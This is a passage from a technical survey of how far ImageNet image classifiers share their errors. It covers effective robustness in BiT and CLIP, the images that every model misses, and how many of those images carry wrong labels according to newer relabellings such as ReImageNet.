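The better evidence for the role of the images comes from people, who could predict with 81.4% accuracy which images were trivial and which impossible for the networks, so the difficulty must be related to something visible in the images. This doesn't explain why the networks find those images difficult. All eleven models learned the 1,000 classes from ImageNet's training images, and a photograph may be impossible for them because that collection contains nothing like it. In that case, neither the photograph alone nor the networks' design would explain the failure,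 and a model trained on different data might classify the photograph correctly.

### What weaker models get right

Even ordinary models never share all their errors. Roth, Thede and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them*, drew 466 random pairs from 301 models in timm, a public library of trained image classifiers. For each pair, they counted the validation images that one model got right and the other got wrong. Even when the first model was up to 20 percentage points less accurate, the images that only it got right made up about 2% of the whole set, or about 1,000 images on ImageNet.

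When the first model is the weaker one, this quantity is the dominance probability, so a value of 2% is consistent with Mania and Sra's limit of 9%. It is also far below the roughly 11% (0.62 × 0.18) that independent errors would produce for models with accuracies of 62% and 82%. The newer and larger collection therefore confirms the older result that models share most of their errors, and it also shows that the unshared errors don't disappear entirely.

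Roth and colleagues call the remainder "complementary knowledge". They compare it with random guessing, which would correct at most 0.1% of the images. A ResNet-50 with randomised weights corrected about 0.03%. This baseline is easy to beat, because a trained model rarely guesses among all 1,000 classes. It may narrow an image down to two breeds of terrier and choose between them almost at random. If two models did this independently on 8% of the images, each would be the only one to get the right answer on 2% of all the images, even if both had learned exactly the same things.

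The images that only the weaker model got right were concentrated in a few classes, and these classes were nearly twice as similar in meaning as ImageNet classes are on average. Roth and colleagues interpret this as evidence that each model has areas of expertise. The pattern could also arise if a model tends to choose one label over similar ones when the image is ambiguous. For example, a model that usually gives hard-to-identify terriers the same breed name will do well on that breed and badly on similar breeds.

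Roth and colleagues then tested whether one model could pass this knowledge to another. In ordinary distillation, one model (the student) trains to reproduce the class probabilities of another (the teacher). When the student was already trained, this usually did harm because the student forgot more than it learned. Its accuracy improved in only 32.5% of cases. Roth and colleagues therefore divided the training images between two teachers. The student learned from the original teacher on images where that teacher gave the correct class a higher probability than the student did, and from a frozen copy of its earlier self on the rest. This method improved the student in 92.5% of transfers, including transfers from weaker teachers.

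The result shows that the differences between models are useful for raising accuracy. It is weaker evidence that the models have learned different things, because combining two noisy predictions can also raise accuracy by removing some of the noise.

### The same kinds of error

Two models can miss different images for the same kinds of reasons. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, sorted the errors of 962 models automatically. Their program first sets aside answers that are defensible, such as "tusker" for an African elephant or the name of a second object in the picture. It then goes through four explanations, from the mildest to the most serious:

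- The model chose a closely related class, such as a cornet for a French horn.
- It named something close to an object that is in the picture but has no class of its own in ImageNet.
- The picture shows an untypical example of its class.
- The model named something that often appears alongside the labelled object but is absent, such as skis in a picture of a ski mask.

The remaining errors count as unexplained failures. Human experts had already reviewed the errors of two models. For one of them, the program and the experts chose the same category for 73% of the errors that both could explain.

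Accuracy predicted the mix of error types well. As models improved, the share of unexplained failures dropped, and for pictures of man-made objects it dropped about three times as fast once accuracy passed 80%. Models of equal accuracy had similar mixes even when they differed in size or design. Among the most accurate models, 28 convolutional networks differed only slightly from 79 vision transformers. Larger pre-training datasets led to somewhat fewer unexplained failures and somewhat more confusions between related classes.

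These proportions don't show which images a model missed. Confusions between related classes made up up to 88% of the remaining errors on animals and other organisms, but two models could both have that figure and confuse different animals. Peychev and colleagues' finding is therefore consistent with a large overlap between models' errors but doesn't demonstrate one.

Untypical examples were the exception, because a model's accuracy on them was not strongly related to its overall accuracy. Peychev and colleagues infer that these images are not inherently hard for every model. The way they identified the images probably contributed to the weak relationship. They took the list from an earlier review of the errors of two leading models, so it leaves out any untypical image that both models got right, which removes part of the advantage that accurate models usually have.

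### Newer models

Two models share an error in the sense of kappa if both are wrong on the same image, even if their wrong answers differ. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) examines how often the wrong answers are also the same. For each error on a set of 500 images, it records what share of the models from other families made the same mistake. Errors that at most a quarter of those models also made were almost five times as common as errors that at least three quarters also made.

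Models were also more likely to keep a wrong answer after the image was altered if most other models shared that answer. With one set of alterations, they kept 61% of the wrong answers that most others shared and 27% of those that few others shared. With a second, more varied set, they kept 19% and 6%. This comparison doesn't control for confidence, and models may simply be more confident in the wrong answers they share. Some of these shared answers may even be correct, and the labels wrong.

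In *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) studied disagreement between models before they choose a class. They used CLIP, DINOv2 (which Meta trained on images without labels or captions) and a vision transformer trained on labelled images. Each model turns an image into a vector. For every test image, they listed the 50 ImageNet training images with the closest vectors in each model, then measured how much the lists overlapped. A small overlap means the models place the image among different neighbours.

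They then trained a small network to predict the overlap from one model's vector alone. Its predictions correlated with the measured overlap at 0.71 to 0.75, depending on which of the three models supplied the vector, so the predictions accounted for about half of the variation between images. With other combinations of models, including newer ones, the correlations were between 0.70 and 0.77. CLIP's vectors also helped predict how much three other models would disagree with one another, with a correlation of 0.58.

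Where these models disagree thus depends partly on the image, much like the difficulty that Meding and colleagues describe. But models with different neighbours don't necessarily make different errors, since two models may list entirely different pictures of the correct breed of terrier and both get the answer right. On nine other datasets, Ma and colleagues compared the measured disagreement on each image with the error of a simple classifier built on CLIP's vectors. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.18, so for two images chosen at random, the one with more disagreement also had the larger error about 59% of the time.

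## Which models get right the images that all the others get wrong?

Most of the overlap figures so far come from networks trained only on ImageNet's training images. Andreassen and colleagues studied networks that had first trained on hundreds of millions of other images, and tracked them during fine-tuning on ImageNet to find out where effective robustness comes from. They also counted how many of the testbed's unsolved images such a network gets right.

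They mainly studied Big Transfer (BiT), a family of large Google networks based on the ResNet design. The largest they used has 152 layers, each four times the usual width, and had been pre-trained on JFT. To fine-tune it on ImageNet, they trained only a new last layer and measured accuracy after every pass through the training images. Their testbed was the same 66 models that Recht and colleagues had gathered for ImageNetV2, which range from three methods that predate modern neural networks, through AlexNet, to PNASNet-5 Large.

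They compared four models with this testbed. Two were the BiT network at its peak effective robustness and the same network at the end of training, when it had converged (stopped improving). The other two were zero-shot CLIP and CLIP with a linear classifier fitted on ImageNet. Both used a smaller public version of CLIP. *Hard or Mislabeled?* puts that version's zero-shot accuracy at 63%, compared with 76% for the best version.

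| Model | Rank by ImageNet accuracy | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 | Dominance probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT at its peak | below AlexNet | high | above the testbed's |
| BiT, converged | fourth, just behind PNASNet-5 Large | about 1 point | similar to the testbed's |
| CLIP, zero-shot | between SqueezeNet and VGG-11 | high | above the testbed's |
| CLIP, fitted classifier | just below ResNet-50 | about 0 | slightly above converged BiT's, on average |

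### How effective robustness rises and vanishes

When fine-tuning begins, the last layer is random and the network is almost always wrong on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Both accuracies then climb, but at first accuracy on ImageNetV2 climbs faster than the testbed's trend predicts. This gives the network effective robustness, meaning higher accuracy on ImageNetV2 than standard models with the same ImageNet accuracy. That lead peaks partway through training and then shrinks to roughly zero, although the network's accuracy on ImageNetV2 keeps improving throughout. A BiT network that started from random weights never had a significant lead.

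On ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, the same network still had some effective robustness at the end of training, unlike on ImageNetV2. Andreassen and colleagues do not know why the results differ.

Most of the experiments on the influence of training data used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for the same ten classes. The peak in effective robustness was generally higher for larger networks and for larger, more varied pre-training datasets. With random subsets of JFT, the peak rose with subset size up to 32 million images and then levelled off, possibly because every network had the same number of training steps. Fine-tuning on the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images gave more effective robustness than fine-tuning on 5,000 random ones, but lower final accuracy.

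They also tested a BiT network on ImageNet without fine-tuning, by matching JFT's classes to ImageNet's by hand. It had about the same effective robustness as the best zero-shot CLIP, but its accuracy was about five points lower. This kind of robustness therefore doesn't require learning from captions.

Part of the rise and fall in effective robustness comes from how it is defined. Under the published fit, a model that lost no accuracy on ImageNetV2 would have an effective robustness of 2.5 points at an ImageNet accuracy of 10%, 13 points at 65%, and 10.4 points at 83%. A model that always avoided a third of the expected loss would therefore also show a peak in the middle. When Andreassen and colleagues divided BiT's effective robustness by the value for a model with no loss, the peak disappeared and the ratio mostly fell during fine-tuning. The definition doesn't explain the final drop to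 zero, though, since a lead of ten points would still have been possible at that accuracy.

A model can also have high effective robustness without any new ability. Andreassen and colleagues point out that a random choice, for each image, between a weak model's answer and a strong model's can produce it. PNASNet-5 Large scores 82.9% on ImageNet and 72.2% on ImageNetV2. Replacing half its answers with random guesses, which are right 0.1% of the time, lowers those scores to 41.5% and 36.2%. The trend predicts 30.9% on ImageNetV2 for a model that scores 41.5% on ImageNet, so the mixture has an effective robustness of 5.3 points, close to that of the best zero-shot CLIP. Yet it gets almost nothing right that PNASNet gets wrong. At the modest accuracies where BiT's effective robustness peaks, the measure alone can't show that a model has learned anything different, so researchers have to examine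 its individual answers.

### Attempts to keep the robustness

The loss of effective robustness does not seem to come from the network forgetting what it learned in pre-training. Andreassen and colleagues took a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. By the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy had dropped from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning, a technique known as a replay buffer, kept ImageNet accuracy at 63% but did not improve effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1, even with a hundred batches of ImageNet images for every batch from CIFAR-10.

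Treating each CIFAR-10 class as a group of ImageNet classes made it possible to keep the pre-trained last layer instead of starting with a random one, but this made no significant difference, with or without replay. Penalising the last layer for moving away from its pre-trained weights did not help either, and a strong penalty kept the network from reaching high accuracy. Gradually removing the easy training images had no effect. Switching to hard images late in training raised effective robustness but lowered accuracy.

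Forgetting inside the network cannot explain the ImageNet result, because only BiT's last layer changed between the peak and convergence. The other layers computed the same features for each image throughout. *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* finds that training all the layers can give lower accuracy on shifted data than training the last layer alone, when the pre-trained network is good and the shift is large. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, likewise conclude that a large pre-training dataset doesn't guarantee robustness after fine-tuning.

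A later method, WiSE-FT, did better. It takes a weighted average of the weights of a zero-shot model and its fine-tuned version. Andreassen and colleagues note in the 2022 journal version of their paper that this produces models with both high accuracy and high effective robustness. At the time, it worked only for models like CLIP.

### The count

Andreassen and colleagues collected the validation images that every testbed model got wrong. These made up 4.8% of the 50,000, or about 2,400 images, nearly the same share that Mania and colleagues had found. Among the new models they tested on these images, a BiT network got 237 right, or about 10%, and zero-shot CLIP got roughly 190 right, or about 8%.

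The 237 images belong to 198 different classes, with at most three in any one class. If they were spread at random over 1,000 equally likely classes, they would fall in about 211, and one or two classes would contain three. The actual spread is only slightly more concentrated, so BiT's extra successes don't come from a few classes that it alone had learned to recognise. Roth and colleagues, by contrast, compared two models and found that the images only the weaker one got right were concentrated in a few classes.

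Andreassen and colleagues looked at all 237 images and saw no pattern. This is weak evidence that none exists, because they don't describe a systematic comparison with the roughly 2,160 images that BiT also missed. A property shared by the 237, such as an unusual camera angle, would be hard to notice without knowing how common it was among the rest.

The 237 images are 0.47% of the validation set, so adding BiT to the other 66 models would raise the share of correct answers by less than half a percentage point, even if someone could always tell which model to trust. However, guessing uniformly among 1,000 classes would get only two or three of the 2,400 right, although guessing among ten plausible classes that include the right one would match BiT's 10%.

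It is also unclear which BiT checkpoint got the 237 images right. The paper attributes them in one place to the effectively robust model with the best ImageNet accuracy, and in another to the best BiT model pre-trained on JFT. Taken literally, both descriptions fit the converged network better, because BiT was less accurate than zero-shot CLIP when its effective robustness peaked. But the paper presents the result as something effectively robust models can do, which fits the checkpoint at that peak.

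The meaning of the count depends on whether the network was tested when its effective robustness peaked or after it converged. At the peak, the network was less accurate than AlexNet, so it would be remarkable if it correctly classified 237 images that PNASNet got wrong. The converged network was nearly as accurate as PNASNet and had been trained on some 300 million additional pictures, so the same count would be less surprising. It would also have little to do with effective robustness, which had almost disappeared by then.

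### A different scale of difficulty?

Andreassen and colleagues report the dominance probabilities separately for all four models, so this ambiguity doesn't affect them. BiT at its peak and zero-shot CLIP had higher dominance probabilities than any testbed model.

Low accuracy doesn't explain this. By the pattern Mania and Sra found, a network ranked below AlexNet should have low values against the best models. A mixture like the one above can't explain it either, because combining half of PNASNet's answers with random guesses would get right only about half as many of the images that another model gets wrong as PNASNet does.

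Andreassen and colleagues interpret the results in terms of difficulty. Images appear to have the same order of difficulty for all standard models, which all get the easy images right, while only the more accurate ones get the harder images right. The order is different for models with high effective robustness, and some images that are hard for standard models are easier for them. Andreassen and colleagues suggest that this difference comes from pre-training on larger and more varied data, which may include pictures unlike anything in ImageNet.

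Difficulty for zero-shot CLIP overlaps heavily with difficulty for the testbed models. If the two were unrelated, CLIP would be right on roughly 63% of the unsolved images, the same rate as on other images. That would be about 1,500 images, but it got only around 190 right. Some of this overlap is unavoidable because wrong labels count against every good model.

It is also unclear whether robust models share a scale of difficulty with each other. If BiT's 237 images and CLIP's 190 were selected independently from the 2,400, about 19 would appear in both sets. A much larger overlap would suggest that both models had learned something the testbed models had not, while an overlap near 19 would suggest that each had its own peculiarities. Andreassen and colleagues don't report the actual overlap.

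### Unusual errors without robustness

CLIP with a fitted classifier complicates the link between robustness and unusual errors. Its effective robustness was about zero, compared with about one point for converged BiT, but its dominance probabilities were slightly higher on average than BiT's, and also higher than those of standard testbed models. Andreassen and colleagues conclude that something in CLIP's pre-training must contribute, such as the use of captions, the training objective or the data, but their experiments don't separate the effects of these.

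*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) supports the first half of this result with a different test. For 89 models, it predicts accuracy on images that lack a class's usual misleading cues, such as a typical background, from accuracy on images where those cues are strongest. Fitting a classifier on ImageNet significantly reduced CLIP's effective robustness on this test. The zero-shot CLIP models correlated least with the other models.

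A model can have many unusual successes without high effective robustness, because effective robustness depends only on how many images the model gets right. The fitted CLIP classifier's unusual errors can cancel out its unusual successes in that count. Conversely, the mixture of PNASNet and random guesses has high effective robustness but almost no unusual successes.

### How unusual is 10%?

Whether 10% is a lot depends on what an ordinary new model would get. To reach 10% in the leave-one-out comparison by Andreassen and colleagues, a testbed model would have to be the only one right on about 267 images (10% of 2,667). They plot these shares but don't list the values, and they discuss only BiT and CLIP.

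The comparison also puts many of the testbed models at a disadvantage, because a model will rarely be the only one to get an image right if the testbed contains another very similar model. The testbed includes two versions each of PNASNet-5 Large, NASNet Large and Inception v4, and three of VGG-16. It had no models that similar to BiT or CLIP, so those two would probably have looked more unusual than these models even if they had learned nothing special.

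A better control would be to retrain a standard network such as ResNet-152 from new random weights and count how many of the 2,400 images it got right. Because the design and data would be the same, any successes would come from chance variation in training. If it got 1% right, such variation might explain about a tenth of BiT's 237 successes, and if it got 5% right, about half. Andreassen and colleagues don't report this experiment. They did train a BiT network from random weights, but they give only its effective robustness, so it's unclear how much of BiT's success on the 237 images is due to JFT and how much to the network's size and design.

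The testbed contains only standard models fully trained on ImageNet. Taori and colleagues' larger collection included networks pre-trained on a billion Instagram images or trained using JFT. Adding them would have left fewer than 2,400 images unsolved, and probably reduced BiT's share as well, if networks with similar training data solve similar images.

### A similar count in 2026

No one appears to have repeated the count exactly with models from 2025 or 2026. *Hard or Mislabeled?*, a study of wrong labels, comes closest. It also tests 66 models, but they are much stronger, with accuracies of up to 88.4%, and several were pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet. All 66 missed the same 1,892 validation images, or 3.8%.

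The paper then tests 36 other models on these images. Twenty-two are zero-shot models similar to CLIP, and the other fourteen were pre-trained on very large collections, some with billions of images, before being fitted to ImageNet. Their average accuracy on the full validation set is 79%.

| Validation images missed by | Number of images | Average accuracy of the 36 models | Best of the 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
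| at least 40 of the 66 | 7,303 | 28% | 41% |
| at least 50 of the 66 | 5,735 | 22% | 35% |
| all 66 | 1,892 | 7% | 13% |

The best model got about 246 of the unsolved images right, almost the same number as BiT in 2021, although the testbed was stronger. The average model got about 130. So other models with very different training data can also get around 10% of the unsolved images right, as BiT did.

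The table also confirms that largely the same images are hard for different models. The more testbed models miss an image, the less likely the other 36 are to get it right, even though they learned from different data and many of them never trained on ImageNet's labels. Wrong labels explain only part of this decline. On images whose labels were confirmed by two separate relabelling efforts, the average still falls from 50% in the first row to 25% in the last, though the 25% is based on only 41 images.

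*Hard or Mislabeled?* doesn't include a retrained standard network either, but one of its tests partly makes up for this. When the same 66 models received new random crops of the 1,892 images, they gave the recorded label for only 0.7% of them, so a slightly different view would not correct most of these failures. The 36 other models give the recorded label about ten times as often. A retrained network's answers would vary more, because its weights would differ too, so 0.7% is probably an underestimate of how many images it would get right. The published averages also combine the zero-shot models with the fitted ones, so they don't show whether effective robustness is related to solving these images.

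## Are the images that every model gets wrong hard, or wrongly labelled?

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) shows an ImageNet photograph of a suspension bridge labelled "pier". Any model that recognises the bridge is marked wrong, so the image may stay unsolved because the models are good. Two flawless classifiers would both be marked wrong and appear to share a failure. The unsolved images in a testbed therefore include both hard pictures and wrongly labelled ones, and the 237 that BiT got right may also include both.

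Haolin Guo measured this mixture in *Hard or Mislabeled?* with 103 classifiers and two sets of corrected labels. Guo describes any rule that keeps only the images certain models get wrong as a failure screen, and the images it keeps as survivors. For every such screen,

error rate among survivors = overall error rate × share of wrongly labelled images that survive / share of all images that survive,

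where "error rate" means the share of images with a wrong label.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 images have wrong labels, and a screen keeps 50 of those and 90 of the 900 correctly labelled images. Of the 140 images left, 50 are wrongly labelled, so the share of wrong labels rises from 10% to about 36%. This share rises whenever a screen removes a larger fraction of the correctly labelled images than of the wrongly labelled ones.

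### Two sets of corrected labels

Guo's main reference is ReImageNet, the new annotation by Volkov and colleagues. They trained seven annotators, who went through all 50,000 validation images and drew a box around each object that stood out at first sight and belonged to one of the 1,000 classes. They found that about 12% of the recorded labels were wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that showed no ImageNet class. A third of the images showed more than one class.

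Some corrections took research. One snake was labelled "Saharan horned viper", but a reverse image search led to a wildlife biologist in Utah, and the snake turned out to be a sidewinder, an almost identical species. Other problems come from the list of classes. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass", originally a lens for starting fires, and "sunglasses", but the photographs in both show the same thing. Volkov and colleagues treat such pairs as equivalent.

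The second reference is ReaL, a relabelling from 2020 in which people accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed, so they could miss an object if no model had proposed its class. Guo compared ReaL with ReImageNet on 48,912 images, leaving out the 2% for which ReImageNet's annotators were unsure. The recorded label is wrong for 3,008 images according to both relabellings, for 2,402 according to ReImageNet alone, and for 4,448 according to ReaL alone.

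They agree on 86% of the images, but mostly on labels that both accept. Their kappa is only 0.39, compared with roughly 0.6 between the errors of two ordinary ImageNet models. People who relabel ImageNet evidently agree that many labels are wrong, but don't agree very well on which ones. The overall shares below are more trustworthy than the verdict on any single image.

### What the unsolved images contain

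ReImageNet has a definite annotation for 1,833 of the 1,892 images that all 66 of Guo's supervised models got wrong. A label counts as wrong here if none of the boxed objects belongs to the recorded class or an equivalent one. By that definition, 11.1% of all validation images are wrongly labelled.

| Images that all 66 models missed | Share |
|---|---|
| The recorded label is wrong | 61% |
| The label is correct, but the image shows several labelled objects | 26% |
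| The label is correct, there is one labelled object, and no model names a class that is present | 11% |

The remaining 2% or so are single-object images to which some model gave another acceptable name. Under ReaL, the share of wrong labels is higher, at 69%.

For 71% of the images, at least one of the 66 models named something that the annotators had also found. With 66 answers per image, some of these matches must be luck, but most of the images that "no model gets right" still received a defensible answer. In many of the multi-object scenes, the models may have named an object other than the labelled one, such as the mouse on a desk instead of the keyboard.

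Only 204 images, or 0.4% of the validation set, are hard in the way a benchmark designer would want. Each shows one labelled object and has a correct label, but all 66 models misclassify it.

No model gave the recorded label for about 1,120 of the 5,410 wrongly labelled images (21%) and for about 715 of the 43,500 correctly labelled ones (1.6%). Wrongly labelled images were therefore roughly thirteen times as likely to be unsolved. At least one model gave the recorded wrong label for the other 79% of the wrongly labelled images, so wrong labels also produce apparent successes.

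Wrong labels account for a larger share of errors in accurate models than in weak ones, because accurate models make fewer real mistakes. The share is 18% for AlexNet and 42% for the most accurate of the 66 models. Guo also ranked all the images by the models' average confidence in the recorded label and took the lowest-ranked ones, as many as there are in the unsolved set. Of these, 58% had wrong labels and 77% were also in the unsolved set. Looking for images that every model misses is therefore much like running a program that detects labelling mistakes.

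Zooming in on images gives another estimate of how many are hard. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, gave five networks trained on ImageNet 324 crops of every image, at 36 scales and nine positions. They counted an image as solved if any network gave any crop a label found in the combined original and ReaL labels. Only 0.39% of images remained unsolved. They sorted these into images with too little visual information, rare forms or poses, illusions, and scenes with objects missing from the labels.

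This is close to Guo's 0.4%, but the two sets may not contain the same images. The test with crops is also very easy to pass, since 324 independent random guesses among 1,000 classes would include the right one for about 28% of images.

### A curve for wrong labels

Guo applied 482 screens to the 66 models, varying how many had to fail and how many views of the image each received. For the 462 screens that did not use the zoom crops, one approximate rule was enough:

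share of wrongly labelled images that survive = e^0.259 × (share of all images that survive)^0.528.

Putting this into the earlier formula gives

error rate among survivors = overall error rate × e^0.259 × (share of all images that survive)^−0.472.

Each time the share of survivors halves, the proportion of them with wrong labels grows by a factor of 2^0.472, or about 1.39. A single ResNet-50 misses 23.5% of the images. The formula predicts that 28% of these have wrong labels, which matches the measured figure. For the 3.7% that all 66 models miss, it predicts about 68%, which is 6 or 7 points too high. Over the 462 screens, the average difference between the predicted and measured figures is 1.4 points.

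To test the curve on models that the fit did not use, Guo built 213 screens from 22 zero-shot models, most of them versions of CLIP or close relatives. Predictions from curves fitted separately to each type of screen were off by 2.4 points on average. Predictions that assumed either that screening changes nothing or that every wrongly labelled image survives were off by at least 29.2 points on average. For 181 screens built from models with very large pre-training collections, the curves' average error was also 2.4 points.

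Models that never trained on ImageNet's labels therefore collect wrong labels at much the same rate as those that did. All these tests used the same validation images, however. Guo's other tests used new images or the rules behind published benchmarks:

| Screen | Images that survive | Wrong labels, measured | Wrong labels, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D's rule, on ImageNet | 10.8% | 41.4% | 41.5% |
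| ImageNet-Hard's rule, on ImageNet | 3.3% | 53.6% | 47.3% |
| ImageNet-A's rule, on 200 ImageNet classes | 2.3% | 24.1% | 60.4% |
| All 66 models wrong, on ImageNetV2 | 7.3% | 66.7% | 45.7% |

The prediction was far off for ImageNet-A because that dataset's rule lets the model choose among only 200 classes, which prevents confusion with the other 800. Far fewer images remain as a result, but the rule is no better at picking out wrong labels. When Guo allowed all 1,000 classes, 6.9% of the images remained and 28% of those had wrong labels, within four percentage points of the prediction.

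On ImageNetV2, the measured share of wrong labels depends on who checks them. An independent human relabelling found 66.7%, more than predicted. Two AI models acting as judges found 53%, after correction for their known error rates, which was less than the 58% predicted for that case. On CIFAR-10, the strictest screens again left a higher share of wrong labels than predicted. Its classifiers rarely fail on correctly labelled images, so few of those remain after screening. In one case, 7 of the 13 remaining images had wrong labels, compared with 0.8% of the whole test set.

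The curve is therefore a fair guide for ImageNet's validation images, but it works poorly on a new collection unless someone first relabels a sample of the images that every model gets wrong.

### Benchmarks made from failures

Many difficult test sets were built by selecting images that models got wrong. Taesiri and colleagues assembled ImageNet-Hard from seven existing datasets by keeping the images that a CLIP model misclassified on all 324 crops. According to *Hard or Mislabeled?*, they then removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong.

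About half of the benchmark's 10,980 images come from ImageNet, so Guo could look them up in ReImageNet. For 32% of these images, none of the accepted answers was correct. One volunteer judged a sample of images from the other sources without seeing any model's answer, and rejected 41% of the labels they could decide on. This second figure is rough because the volunteer was unsure about more than a quarter of the images, and some photographs from ObjectNet may have looked wrongly labelled only because the object was hard to recognise.

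ImageNet-A shows that a benchmark built from images that models misclassify need not be full of labelling mistakes. It began with photographs that ResNet-50 networks got wrong, but people then selected the clear, single-object images by hand. The same volunteer found wrong labels in 10% of the images they could judge, about the same rate as in ImageNet itself. This estimate is also very uncertain, ranging from 7% to 37% depending on how the unclear images are counted.

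Correcting the labels can change conclusions about robustness as well as accuracy. Guo computed the 22 zero-shot models' average effective robustness on ImageNet-Hard, in percentage points, relative to the trend among ordinary supervised models.

| Part of ImageNet-Hard | Original answers | Corrected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole benchmark | −3.7 | +2.1 |
| ImageNet half, corrected by people | −12.5 | −8.4 |
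| Other sources, corrected by two AI judges | +6.5 | +14.7 |

On the whole benchmark, the corrections move the zero-shot models from less robust than the trend predicts to more robust. This reversal depends on the AI judges' corrections, and the judges chose from lists of classes that a CLIP-like model had helped to compile. With human corrections alone, the models gain about four points and stay well below the trend. Low scores are also to be expected on images selected because CLIP had failed on them. The corrections favour zero-shot models in both halves, but they don't settle whether those models are robust on hard images.

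### Reviewing a strong model's mistakes

Screening finds images that many models miss. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) instead examined every mistake made by one strong model, a vision transformer with three billion parameters and an ImageNet accuracy of 89.5%. The study used 20,000 validation images for which an earlier panel had listed several acceptable answers. The model made 676 apparent mistakes even when any of those answers counted as correct.

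In 221 cases, the model gave an answer that no earlier model had given, so nobody had reviewed it. A panel of five researchers reviewed each one and discussed any disagreements. In 140 of the 221 cases, they judged the model's answer correct or the recorded label wrong. One such answer was "taxi" for a car whose only obvious sign of being a taxi was its yellow colour. A bridge in the background identified the city, and a search showed that the city's taxis were the same car model and had the same style of number plate.

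After also reviewing the older decisions, the panel still judged 378 of the 676 answers to be mistakes. It then reviewed 198 new answers from a second model, which had an accuracy of 90.9%, and overturned the verdict on 92 of them. An answer that no other model has given may therefore be correct, even though the usual scoring counts it as a mistake.

The panel considered about 40% of the remaining mistakes obvious to any person who understood the classes, such as labelling pieces of dough "jigsaw puzzle". The second model was left with 249 mistakes, and on at least 143 of them it gave the same wrong answer as the first model. Careful labelling removes much of the apparent overlap between models, but their errors are still not independent.

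Vasudevan and colleagues built ImageNet-M from the obvious mistakes. It is a set of 68 images on which at least three of four strong models had made such a mistake. The first model scores zero by construction. Of the other three, a zero-shot model got the most right, 24, although it was the least accurate of the four on the larger set. Most models from AlexNet to the ResNets got between 10 and 25 right, and one later fine-tuned model got 42. The set is too small for fine comparisons, and the way it was selected lowers the scores of the four models used to make it. But five people checked its labels, and it contains images that strong models miss and weaker ones sometimes get right.

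Vasudevan and colleagues also found exact copies of 797 validation images in ImageNet's training set, always under a different label. When they removed the copies and retrained a ResNet-50, the share of these images for which it gave the validation label rose from 26.9% to 40.2%. In a sample of the copies, about two thirds of the training labels were acceptable answers for the image. Such an image can count as hard simply because the model has learned another correct label for it.

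### When the "correct" model repeats the mistake

A review that starts from models' errors will miss a wrongly labelled image if every model under review predicts the wrong label, as Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge. Relabelling from scratch avoids this problem and also shows how often models' predictions match a wrong label.

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures needed to work this out. It compares ordinary classifiers with language models that also accept images, using an earlier part of the new annotation that covers 31,250 images from 625 classes. On 2,972 of these images, the annotators rejected the recorded label and chose a different ImageNet class. If a model's answer is right by the old labels but wrong by the new ones, the model must have given the rejected label on one of those 2,972 images. The table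 is calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Type | Gives the rejected label | Names a class that is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | trained on ImageNet labels | 61% | 28% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | trained on ImageNet labels | 58% | 29% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | zero-shot, similar to CLIP | 48% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | multimodal language model | 38% | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL | multimodal language model | 30% | 39% |

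EVA-02 is the most accurate of these models, at 90% by the original labels. On wrongly labelled images, it predicts the original, wrong label about twice as often as it names something that is in the image. This is probably because ImageNet's training labels came from the same process and contain similar mistakes, which a network can learn. SigLIP 2 also often predicts the wrong label, even though it wasn't trained on ImageNet's labels. Perhaps the image searches that supplied those labels sometimes produced the same mistakes that appear in the web captions CLIP-like models learn from.

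Corrected labels help the language models most. GPT-4o gained 6 points and PaliGemma 2 gained 10.8, while EVA-02 lost 0.1. Part of the gain comes from accepting several answers for a crowded scene, and weaker models also have more room to improve. Kisel and colleagues also found that the language models' right and wrong answers correlated only weakly with those of other classifiers, even under the new labels.

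Some of the rejected labels in the table may be right. Annotators rechecked the images on which GPT-4o disagreed with the new annotation, about half of the 2,972. Where the first annotation had given a single new label, they dropped it entirely in 50.6% of cases. They saw GPT-4o's answer among the anonymous options, which may have influenced them, and a bad correction doesn't mean that the original label was right. Still, in some cases where models appear to repeat a mistake, they must be correctly recognising what the first annotators missed.

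When an image is wrongly labelled, the only model marked correct has repeated the annotator's mistake, and a model that is alone in being marked wrong may be right. We can only infer how this affects BiT's 237 images, because Andreassen and colleagues counted them five years before ReImageNet. For a screen as strict as their testbed, Guo's single curve predicts that about 60% of the unsolved images, some 1,400 of the 2,400, have wrong labels.

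Wrong labels probably make up a smaller share of BiT's successes than of the unsolved images as a whole, since a model is less likely to match a wrong label than a correct one. Guo's 36 other models, which gave the recorded label for 7% of the unsolved images, allow a rough estimate. Wrong labels account for 61% of these images and 63% of the models' errors on them. By subtraction, about a third of the models' successes were on wrongly labelled images, although rounding in the published figures allows anything from a sixth to a half. At the same rate, around 80 of BiT's 237 successes would be matches to wrong labels, with a range of about 40 to 115.

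That would weaken, but not refute, the claim that BiT recognised things that no standard model could. The estimate could also be too low for BiT, because it was fine-tuned on ImageNet's labels, whereas most of the 36 models were zero-shot. On the other hand, BiT may have named the right object in many of the remaining 2,160 images without getting credit, and so may the models in the testbed.

Looking up the 237 images in the new labels would settle most of this question. A single-object image with a confirmed label would count as a real success for BiT. In a crowded scene, BiT would have recognised a real object, but other models might have named other objects that were also present. An image with a rejected label would be excluded. Because the two relabellings often disagree, the safest check would use only verdicts that both support. It would also compare the answers of BiT and the testbed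 models on all 2,400 images, not just the 237 where BiT's answer matches the old label.

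## What makes one model's errors differ from another's?

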